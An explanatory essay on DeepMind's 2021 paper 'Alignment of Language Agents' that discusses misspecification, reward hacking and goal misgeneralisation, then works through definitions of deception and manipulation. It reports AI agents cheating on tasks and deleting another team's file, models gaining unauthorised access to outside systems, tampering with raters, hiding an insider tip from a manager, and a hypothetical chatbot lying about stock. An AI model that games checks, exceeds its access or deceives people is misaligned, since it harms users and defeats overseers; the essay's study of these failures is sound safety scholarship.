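# The 2021 DeepMind paper "Alignment of Language Agents"

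## What the paper claims and what it argued against

*Alignment of Language Agents* is a March 2021 paper by Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Vladimir Mikulik and Geoffrey Irving, all then at DeepMind. It discusses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people want, for systems that only produce text. Kenton and colleagues claim that such systems can do serious harm even when nobody intends it, because designers easily build something other than what they had in mind. They call this accidental gap misspecification, and they look for it in the training data, the training process and the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They trace four kinds of bad behaviour to it: deception, manipulation, harmful content and objective gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective by exploiting its flaws.

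The paper appeared ten months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model that wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. Language models were growing very quickly. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT, a leading model of 2019, at 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 at 175 billion. Kenton and colleagues ran no experiments on these models. They offer definitions, arguments and a handful of examples from other people's work, so most of the evidence for or against their claims has to come from later research.

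### How these systems learn, and what it means to align them

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In the standard construction, which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, set out, the model estimates each word from the words before it. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the whole passage. For a sentence of three words:

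p(the cat sleeps) = p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sleeps | the cat)

The upright bar means "given". To train the model, developers take huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, a program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training doesn't reward truth as such, so a false sentence that people often write counts as a good prediction. Weidinger and colleagues attribute part of the misinformation problem to this.

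Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. Each action earns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In chess the reward is easy to define, since a program can check who won. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or an honest answer, so developers collect human judgements of the system's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use the reward model's scores to train the first system. Errors can come from the human judgements or from the reward model's predictions of them.

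"Aligned" can mean several things here. Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot on patients' ratings.

- **Behaviour alignment** asks only whether the chatbot does what people want, whatever goes on inside it.
- **Intent alignment** asks whether it is trying to do what they want. A chatbot could pass this test and still give bad advice out of ignorance.
- **Incentive alignment** is about the objective: are the answers that earn the best ratings also the answers people want? Soothing but wrong advice might well earn five stars.
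- **Inner alignment** is about what the chatbot has actually learned. Even with flawless ratings, it may have picked up a goal that matched the right one during training and comes apart from it in new situations.

Kenton and colleagues take behaviour as their standard. This is also why they can define deception and manipulation without reference to intent.

### Can a system that only writes do serious harm?

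Kenton and colleagues define a language agent as a machine learning system whose only actions are natural-language outputs. Examples include GPT-3 and a program that learns to play text-based games by reinforcement learning. The authors contrast language agents with delegate agents, such as robots, which act in the world on a person's behalf.

Most earlier work on AI accidents had delegate agents in mind. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) built their survey around an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one, or put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They wrote that systems that only give people recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They were more concerned about systems that directly control, for example, an industrial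 process, because people cannot necessarily correct or oversee the damage.

Amodei and colleagues spent only two sentences on this contrast between systems that give advice and systems that act directly, but there is a good argument behind it. A sentence on a screen has most of its effects through a person, who can ignore the advice, check it or ask somebody else, and bad advice that nobody follows usually changes nothing. When a robot breaks a vase, the damage is done before anyone notices the mistake. The claim is also modest, because Amodei and colleagues only compare two kinds of system, qualify the claim with "typically", and add that safety problems can exist without autonomy.

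Kenton and colleagues answer that this argument relies on human judgment as the safeguard, and language can influence human judgment. A system that deceives or manipulates its reader damages the check that was supposed to make it safe. They single out two dangers. One is feedback tampering, where a system influences the person who rates it so that the ratings become more favourable. The other is that a system might persuade a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet or control of machinery.

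The gatekeeper worry is older than the paper. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied what they called an Oracle AI, a system that acts only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Kenton and colleagues keep the idea that a narrow channel does not make a system safe, but they apply it to a different sort of system. The 2012 paper is about how to contain machines at or above human intelligence. The 2021 paper is about systems like GPT-3, which also chat, summarise and negotiate, and it focuses on problems caused by ordinary design mistakes. If such mistakes are the source of the trouble, people can take the problem seriously without first settling whether superintelligence is coming.

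Some text can also hurt its reader without any clever persuasion. Kenton and colleagues cite a group of doctors who tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients. When asked "Should I kill myself?", it answered "I think you should". Kenton and colleagues also worry about less obvious harms, such as a system that repeats a society's prejudices so widely that they become harder to challenge.

In 2021, the paper's reply about gatekeepers was little more than an argument, since it has no case of a trained model persuading people to give it more freedom. The chatbot exchange came from a trial, so it shows a harmful output but not an injured patient. It does expose a weakness in the opposing view, though. A person in crisis is badly placed to filter advice, and so is anyone who asks a legal or medical question because they don't know the answer. Weidinger and colleagues add that systems which seem human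 may lead users to overestimate them and rely on them unsafely. Human review works well for an expert with time and a second source, but it works worst for the people who depend most on the answer. This part of the reply holds up without assuming superhuman persuasion. The rest depends on whether training really produces deceptive and manipulative systems, which nobody could settle by argument alone.

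### Why start with language agents?

Kenton and colleagues gave several reasons for working on language agents first, including that the models were improving fast and that companies would probably deploy them soon. Both reasons have held up well. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3, to the public in November 2022, twenty months after the paper.

They also hoped that language agents would be easier to align than other systems, partly because the range of possible actions is restricted. This is less convincing, as an example from Amodei and colleagues shows. They discuss a measure called empowerment, roughly the amount of information that an agent's choices can carry into the future state of its surroundings. An agent whose only choice is whether to press a button scores a single bit, even if the button cuts the power to a million houses. So an agent with few possible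 actions can still have enormous effects. A language agent also has many possible actions, given how many different paragraphs it could write. The restriction does provide a record, since everything a pure language agent does is text that people can read afterwards.

The last reason was that a language agent, unlike a robot arm, might be able to explain itself in words. That was a fair hope, but the same training that shapes the agent's answers also shapes its explanations. If human raters reward explanations that sound plausible, training will favour them whether or not they are true, and Kenton and colleagues' own worries about deception will apply to explanations too. Explanations make oversight easier only if somebody can check them against whatever produced the answer.

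### What the focus on accidents leaves out

Kenton and colleagues set aside malicious use, unequal access to the benefits, job losses, and undue trust in machines that seem human, so that they could isolate what goes wrong when everyone means well. That is a reasonable limit, though the omitted problems are not small. Malicious use is now well documented. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including scams, surveillance and influence operations.

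The focus on accidents looks even narrower next to the work of Bender and colleagues, who presented their paper in the same month. They ask whether language models can be too big, starting with the environmental harm. They cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also point out that emissions from large English models contribute to climate change that harms residents of the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, while nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

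These problems can arise without a mistake. If a company got exactly the model it wanted, Kenton and colleagues would find no misspecification, but the emissions would be just as high and the benefits just as unevenly spread.

The two papers do overlap on training data, as both object to huge collections of biased web text. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a problem of control, because the dataset is too large for the designer to collect or audit and so fails to capture what the designer wanted. Bender and colleagues treat gathering more text than anyone can document as a choice, and they recommend budgeting for curation at the start and keeping datasets small enough to document. Their argument is stronger, because when a designer knowingly trains on data that nobody has checked, the resulting failures are not simply accidents.

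DeepMind researchers filled many of the gaps themselves. In December 2021 Weidinger and colleagues, a group that included four of the six authors of the March paper, published a list of 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction, which is where undue trust belongs
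- automation, access and environmental harms, which take in job quality and unequal benefits

They marked each risk as either observed or anticipated, and they adopted the March paper's definition of a language agent. They left out risks that seemed to depend on capabilities several years away, and cited the March paper as addressing some of them. This split is slightly awkward because Kenton and colleagues had drawn many of their examples from existing systems.

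### Where the line between the two kinds of agent has gone

Kenton and colleagues admitted that their distinction between language agents and delegate agents was fuzzy, since one could connect a language agent's outputs to physical machinery. Developers now routinely make such connections, mostly to software. The model still produces only text, but a program scans that text for commands, runs any it finds (a web search, say, or a piece of code) and feeds the result back to the model, which uses it to write the next command. By the 2021 definitions, the model is still a language agent, but the model and the program together are a delegate agent.

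A case from 2026 shows how much can depend on the surrounding program. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic explained in a follow-up that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards included in the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

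The incidents give some support to both sides of the old dispute. The intrusions happened because the system could act on other computers, and Amodei and colleagues worried about that kind of direct control. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed the transcripts, so nobody was checking the system's output before it took effect. On the other hand, the restriction to a sealed exercise, which was supposed to keep the system harmless, depended on a setting that somebody got wrong. Kenton and colleagues would recognise that as a gap between what the designers intended and what they built. We can learn little from this case about the harm that words alone can do, because the system's output was commands to computers and didn't persuade anyone.

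The meaning of "language agent" has changed along with the technology. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) use the term for a program that repeatedly calls a language model to pursue a goal. The program stores its goals, plans and observations as ordinary sentences, which the model uses to choose the next action. One of their examples is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants plan their days in this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such programs are easier to align because people can state the goals in plain language and read the plans. They suggest that this should cut estimates of the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by roughly a factor of ten. Their argument concerns systems that act autonomously in an environment, most of which Kenton and colleagues would have called delegate agents, so it does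 not rebut the argument Kenton and colleagues made about language agents.

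## Whether designers' mistakes explain the failures

Kenton and colleagues trace bad behaviour in language agents to misspecification, which they define as any gap between what the designer intended (the ideal specification) and what the designer built (the design specification). Their explanation therefore depends on what counts as a specification, and they use the word very broadly. For a reinforcement learning system, it covers the rewards, the training environment and the learning algorithm.

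### Flawed data and harmful text

The clearest examples come from web text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web that contains plenty of prejudice and error. The company tried to clean the data with an automatic filter that scored each page by its resemblance to WebText, a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. Such a filter inherits the faults of the collection it is based on, and Kenton and colleagues cite evidence of bias in WebText too.

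"Alignment of Language Agents" also predicted that developers would soon train models on text written by other models, because that text would spread across the web and be scraped. A model that learns from its own output could grow more confident in whatever it already tended to write. Later experiments suggest that the danger depends on whether the human text is kept. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learned from its predecessor's output, quality declined and unusual material disappeared. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this collapse by adding the generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. The web is closer to the second experiment, since old human writing stays available. That makes a collapse less likely, but a model could still pick up its predecessors' errors.

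Kenton and colleagues blame flawed data for much of the harmful content that language models produce. In the doctors' trial, for example, GPT-3 endorsed a patient's suicide. "I think you should" is an ordinary reply to questions that begin with "Should I", and next-word training doesn't penalize it more heavily when it could kill somebody. The explanation fits well but not completely, because the doctors had also given GPT-3 a job that OpenAI never trained it for.

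Some harm shows up only across many outputs. A single sentence about a male doctor is fine, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male repeats a stereotype to everyone who uses it. Kenton and colleagues cite StereoSet, a 2020 test that showed strong stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion in popular models. The model causes this harm by doing its stated task well, since it has accurately learned the patterns in web text. It's harder to say whether the designer should have wanted half the doctors to be women or a share that matches the real one in the reader's country. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that efforts to produce more ethical language involve value judgements that could be mistaken. Designers who haven't made those judgements have no clear intention that the system could fail to meet.

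### A flawed training process

Good data doesn't help much if the designer picks the wrong learning algorithm. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with agents that people sometimes interrupt. A designer may want such an agent to learn as though interruptions never happened, since otherwise it might learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ on exactly this point. Both estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

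Q-learning: reward + value of the *best available* next action

SARSA: reward + value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor worth 10 points or a longer route worth 6. Half the time, a supervisor in the corridor makes the robot turn back, and it earns nothing. Q-learning values the corridor at 10, because the best next action is to carry on. SARSA averages the actual outcomes and values the corridor at 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route and avoid the supervisor. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that Q-learning converges on behaviour that ignores interruptions and that SARSA does not. A designer who wanted the robot to ignore interruptions but chose SARSA would have made a mistake, even though every reward was correct.

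The paper's other example is closer to language. A company might publish a system's forecasts and reward the system when they come true. If the system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the forecast, earning the system its full reward. This training favours answers that make themselves true, although the designers wanted accurate predictions. The problem arises because the answer can affect the outcome that decides its score. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that designers should reward such a system only for answers that nobody reads.

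### Questions that training didn't cover

In 2020 Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. One was which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, a play on the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence with no meaning. GPT-3 replied that they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Arram Sabeti then put a few examples of how to handle nonsense into the prompt. With these examples, GPT-3 responded sensibly to this question and some others, but it still gave nonsense answers to many.

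Kenton and colleagues treat this as a case of distributional shift. Designers often don't consider what inputs a system will get outside its training data, and even those who do can't easily list all the possibilities. Ordinary testing may not help either, because many models can do equally well on the training data and on test data from the same source, yet behave differently on other data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020.

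The nonsense questions are a slightly awkward example, though, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, and a silly answer is a plausible continuation of a silly question. We could equally blame the training objective. Sabeti's result supports that reading, because GPT-3 could sometimes identify nonsense, but usually did so only when the prompt called for it.

### Objective gaming

A flaw in the reward is worse than most other flaws, because training pushes the system towards whatever scores well, including the errors. Kenton and colleagues explain this with Goodhart's law, an idea from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some simple arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose a reward model's score for a summary consists of the summary's true quality plus an error:

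score = quality + error

If quality and error are independent and both follow the same bell curve around zero, a summary with a score of 4 has, on average, 2 points of quality and 2 points of error. Someone who picks the highest-scoring summary is therefore selecting partly for quality and partly for error.

In this simple case, a higher score still means a better summary on average. But in 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model to train a system that writes summaries. Kenton and colleagues report that the system eventually produced summaries that got high scores from the reward model but low ratings from people. The likely reason is that training produces new summaries rather than just choosing among ordinary ones. These become increasingly unlike the summaries that people had judged, and the reward model's errors can be much larger on them.

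The second of Kenton and colleagues' language examples does not involve a reward model. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate by practising against earlier versions of themselves. The agents drifted into a language that worked well against those earlier versions but made no sense to humans. This is a very clear case of a designer's mistake, because the researchers wanted people to understand the agents but rewarded only successful negotiation.

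In 2021 these two cases were nearly all the evidence of gaming by language agents, although researchers had many examples from other systems, such as a boat in a racing game that went round in circles. There is far more evidence now. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still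 using.

Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Such large differences, even between one company's models, suggest that how developers train a model greatly affects how often it cheats.

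Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. CyberScoop reported that the rate didn't depend on how capable a model was, and that the researchers suspected training and alignment techniques were responsible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. It also compares two closely related DeepSeek models, and the one with more reinforcement learning cheated substantially more on identical tasks. This comparison is the most direct support for Kenton and colleagues, because flawed rewards cause harm through reinforcement learning.

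These figures need some care because most of the tests involve delegate agents rather than pure language agents, and rates vary a lot with the tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that one Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of tasks. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than the 2021 idea of objective gaming. The agent that deleted another team's file may have acted on a habit that training rewarded, or it may have failed to check who was using the file.

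*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether clear instructions stop models from cheating, using 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Explicit instructions not to cheat, including a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated under the strictest version, and in four models an instruction against cheating increased it. So much of the cheating came from requirements that nobody had spelled out. The rest could still come from mistakes in training, but a better-written task isn't enough to remove it.

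Other agents can affect whether a model cheats as much as its instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A developer who finds little cheating when testing a model on its own could still see a lot of it once the model joins a team.

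### Can a correct specification still produce the wrong goal?

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the main objection to the 2021 account in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They argue that a system can learn the wrong goal even when designers reward exactly the right behaviour. Kenton co-wrote both papers. In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as skilfully and did worse than it would have by moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

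Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary breakdown, such as when they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, achieving nothing. In goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its abilities in the new situation and could do the intended task with a little tuning or a better prompt, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to have desires or a goal stored inside the network.

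In an example from language, researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about simple sums. Each sum had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. The ten dialogues contained no mistakes, but they fitted two different rules, "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first", and Gopher behaved as if it had learned the second.

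Kenton and colleagues' category of distributional shift seems to cover such cases, because their idea of a specification includes the environment, and the designers of the sphere world never included a partner that went the wrong way. Shah and colleagues use "specification" more narrowly, for the function that scores the system. The same failure can therefore count as misspecification under the 2021 paper's definition and as goal misgeneralisation under the 2022 paper's, without any disagreement about what happened.

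Under the broad definition, the word "mistake" means very little. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and goes on booking restaurants after she asks for video calls. Its designers wanted it to follow her preferences, so the result differs from what they intended. But it seems odd to call their failure to plan for a pandemic a mistake in the same sense as Lewis and colleagues' failure to reward intelligible language.

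Chance is a further problem, because two training runs with the same data, rewards and algorithm can produce different goals, depending partly on the random numbers from which the network starts. If one run turns out well and the other badly, the specification can't be the whole explanation, since it was the same in both. Kenton and colleagues could reply that a better specification would have ruled out the bad result. Perhaps it would, but then only a perfect specification is free of mistakes. Their account excludes malicious use and misunderstandings by users, but it's hard to think of a lasting fault in a system's own behaviour that it would exclude.

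Designers' mistakes are a good explanation for the behaviour of the negotiating agents and for much biased text. Whether they also explain goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on how "mistake" is defined.

### What the categories are good for

The best defence of the three categories is that they tell designers where to make repairs. Lewis and colleagues could have run their negotiations for twice as long without getting intelligible English, because the reward didn't depend on it. They needed to change the reward. One of the games that Shah and colleagues built needed a change to the training instead. Their agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. After training in short rounds, in which monsters were nearly always present, it went on collecting shields when the monsters were gone. Longer training rounds fixed this with no change to the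 reward.

The wrong repair can even do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that judges how good they are. Better predictions normally help such a system in unfamiliar situations, but if its judgement is biased, better predictions only make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

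Designers can't always tell which repair they need. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful requests in training and learned to be informative even when the request was harmful, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such answers, which would mean the feedback was flawed. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other.

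For mixed cases, *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes asking whether the main cause was incorrect rewards or the model's own tendencies in generalising. With InstructGPT, there may not have been a main cause. But OpenAI didn't need to find one before acting, because it could add more harmful requests to the training data and give its raters clearer instructions at the same time.

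## Whether deception and manipulation require intent

A designer who wants to stop a system from deceiving people first has to recognise deception. In everyday use, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false, and it isn't clear that a language model tries to do anything. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by using a definition from biology, where researchers have the same difficulty with animals.

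### A definition from animal signals

The biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, call a signal deceptive when three conditions hold:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the signaller and (b) is appropriate if Y means X.
3. X is not the case.

For example, birds usually give an alarm call (Y) when a predator is near (X). If a bird gives the call when no predator is near, and the others flee and leave their food to the caller, the call is deceptive.

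Searcy and Nowicki took most of this from a 1986 definition by Robert Mitchell and added condition 2(a). Without it, a bird that mistook a falling branch for a hawk would count as a deceiver. In biology, an action benefits an animal if it leads to more of the animal's genes in later generations. The definition leaves out intentions and beliefs because a false alarm has the same benefits and harms whether or not the caller meant to fool anyone. Biologists call this functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception, which requires the signaller to intend to cause a false belief.

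Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to an AI signaller and a human receiver. They say the system benefits when it does better on its training objective, such as by getting a higher reward, or on an objective that we infer from its behaviour in new situations. They leave out intent because it is hard to ascribe to existing systems, and perhaps to future ones. They keep the benefit requirement because it separates deception from error. A system can produce false statements for many reasons, including chance, and designers may never eliminate them all, but they can change the reward if a falsehood earns one.

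Kenton and colleagues make one change to Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception, which is that withholding a signal can also be deceptive. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded this, partly because nobody expects rivals or potential mates to cooperate. Kenton and colleagues include it because they want AI systems to cooperate with people.

That is reasonable, but it makes the definition harder to apply. The philosopher Birch argues in *Altruistic Deception* (2019) that condition 2(b) is too permissive if we take it literally, because a response can suit meanings that the signal never had. For example, fleeing is an appropriate response to an alarm call about a leopard, but it would also be appropriate if the call meant that poachers were coming. A truthful leopard warning would then count as deceptive whenever the caller benefited and there were no poachers. This is easy to fix for words,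 since most sentences have a meaning that speaker and listener share, but silence has no such meaning. Every answer leaves something out, and somebody has to decide which omissions a reader could reasonably take as information.

White lies also count as deception, because the definition applies whether or not the falsehood helps the person who hears it. Kenton and colleagues would rather know when a system's statements are untrue, even if they are kind. However, Birch notes that requiring a benefit to the sender can rule out purely altruistic deception. Suppose a chatbot tells a nervous student that a weak essay is excellent. Under the 2021 definition, this is deception only if the student's response earns the system something, such as a high rating, and is otherwise an error.

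### The definition of manipulation

Kenton and colleagues call a language agent's communication manipulative if a human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if the response has at least one of these causes:

- Something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation.
- The human has adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion.
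- The human is under pressure, because the agent will impose a cost on anyone who doesn't do what it says.

Each cause in the paper's definition of manipulation comes from a philosophical theory that misses some cases. A theory that treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, for example, leaves out charm and emotional blackmail. Joining the theories with "or" fills these gaps but also includes a lot of harmless behaviour. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could include a sad story, a joke that misleads the listener until the punchline, or graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. They accept this because they would rather be aware of every case and then decide which ones matter. That policy is sensible for a monitor that flags messages for review but bad for training, because penalising everything that fits the definition could produce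 a model that can't tell a story.

"Alignment of Language Agents" also defines manipulation without requiring intent. It cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even human manipulators need not be aware of any intention to manipulate.

### "Only two left"

Suppose an online shop trains a sales chatbot by reinforcement learning and gives it one point for every sale. A customer wants to think overnight about a pair of headphones. The chatbot writes "only two left", although the warehouse holds 200, and the customer buys a pair at once.

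The chatbot's message is deception under the 2021 definition. The customer registered the message and bought quickly, which would have been appropriate in a shortage, but there was no shortage. The purchase earned the chatbot a point. The message is also manipulation, because the customer bought the headphones as a result of a false belief. We can reach both conclusions without knowing what went on inside the chatbot.

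If there are two pairs left, the message isn't deceptive. It could still be manipulative if it rushed the customer into deciding without thinking, but a careful buyer would also want to know how much stock is left. Philosophers don't agree on what counts as bypassing someone's deliberation, so it's unclear whether the message meets the definition. The pressure condition doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't causing the shortage. It would apply if the chatbot threatened to cancel a discount.

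Now suppose the message is false but the shop rewards the chatbot only for polite language, not for sales. The falsehood then counts as an error rather than deception, although the customer is just as misled. This distinction is awkward if we want to protect customers, but designers can infer from it that changing the reward for sales won't help.

The hardest case is a chatbot that has only learned to predict the next word, and writes "only two left" because thousands of advertisements do. During training, its loss (the quantity that training reduces) for each word is:

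loss = −log p(the word that actually came next)

If the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5 and the advertisement continues with "two", the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.11. Whether a customer buys anything doesn't affect the loss, because the text already exists when training begins. If benefit means lower loss, a pure next-word predictor can't deceive anybody, however many false advertisements it writes. This result is strange because "Alignment of Language Agents" uses GPT-3 as a main example of a language agent.

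*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar objection. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that we can tell from an agent's objective function whether a person's behaviour benefits it. The 2023 paper replies that the objective alone often isn't enough, because a model can learn manipulation by imitating manipulative text on the internet. For example, it can pick up the phrase "only two left" from copywriters who profited from it, even though the model gets no such reward. The problem then comes from the training data, so we need to look at the whole training setup.

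Kenton and colleagues could instead infer the system's objective from its behaviour. If the chatbot tells hesitant customers that there is a shortage but never says so to those who have already paid, it behaves as though its objective were sales, and a sale then counts as a benefit. This would make the definition workable in some cases. But inferring a system's objective from how its behaviour changes with the circumstances is already much of what people do when they attribute intentions.

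### The case for requiring intent

Many researchers still define deception as intentional. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, defines deception by a language model as a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

The best argument for requiring intent comes from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which compares three examples. A stick insect's body fools predators all the time, without the insect deciding anything. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently against a different opponent. All three can mislead others to their own advantage, but they would respond very differently to an attempt to stop them. Developers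 can measure flattery in a chatbot and train against it, because the chatbot isn't working against the measurement. A system that reasons about what its overseers believe might behave well whenever they test it. A definition based on effects alone groups these two systems together, although the second is much more dangerous.

Intent may also be easier to define than Kenton and colleagues expected. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, helped Francis Rhys Ward and others develop a causal test for it in 2023. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that, under this test, an agent intended an outcome if some other course of action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed.

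Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate the test with a small war game. An army is either strong or weak, and its opponent can't see which. The army gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army is retreating. Since 90% of armies are strong, the opponent does best by attacking only those that retreat. A weak army therefore gets these scores:

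| | Retreat | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent attacks only armies that retreat | 1 | 2 |
| Opponent never attacks | 3 | 2 |

The weak army defends, which makes it look strong. If nobody were going to attack anyway, it would retreat. So it defends in order to prevent an attack, and the bluff is intentional. This test for intent uses only choices and scores and does not require any claim about consciousness.

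We would check whether the sales chatbot still writes "only two left" to customers who have already paid. If it does, the phrase is probably a habit, but if it stops, it was probably writing the phrase to make the sale.

This is harder with a real language model than in a game with known scores. When we tell a model that the customer has already paid, we also change the text it is continuing, so it may just produce what people usually write after a purchase. Smith and colleagues add that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a deceptive character rather than trying to mislead anyone.

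Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, comes fairly close to running such a test. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had used an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. Gemma's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, so the chance to mislead somebody did affect the answers. The effect also depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question had a positive form, but only 8 points and 1 point when it had a negative one. If the models had a settled plan to deceive the manager, the effect should not depend so much on the question's grammar.

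These two models seem to fall between the dog and the poker player. The functional definition is better for protecting customers, who lose the same money whether or not a model intends to deceive them. Intent matters for predicting whether a fix will last, and the causal test gives developers something to measure.

### Four ways to narrow the definition

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single definition of manipulation. They describe four features that a definition might include, which in the chatbot's case lead to these questions:

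- **Incentives:** would influencing customers have raised the chatbot's reward in training?
- **Intent:** does it make sense to see the chatbot as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective?
- **Covertness:** how far are customers unaware of the way the chatbot is influencing them?
- **Harm:** does the influence leave customers worse off?

They object that a definition without intent covers too much. A system that learns by reinforcement tries unusual actions, partly at random. If the chatbot writes "only two left" once while exploring and makes a sale, its behaviour is covert, harmful and rewarded, but it seems accidental. This is a fair objection to calling the chatbot manipulative, but less so to calling the message manipulative. The reward also makes the chatbot more likely to write the same thing again, so a developer would want to notice the accident early.

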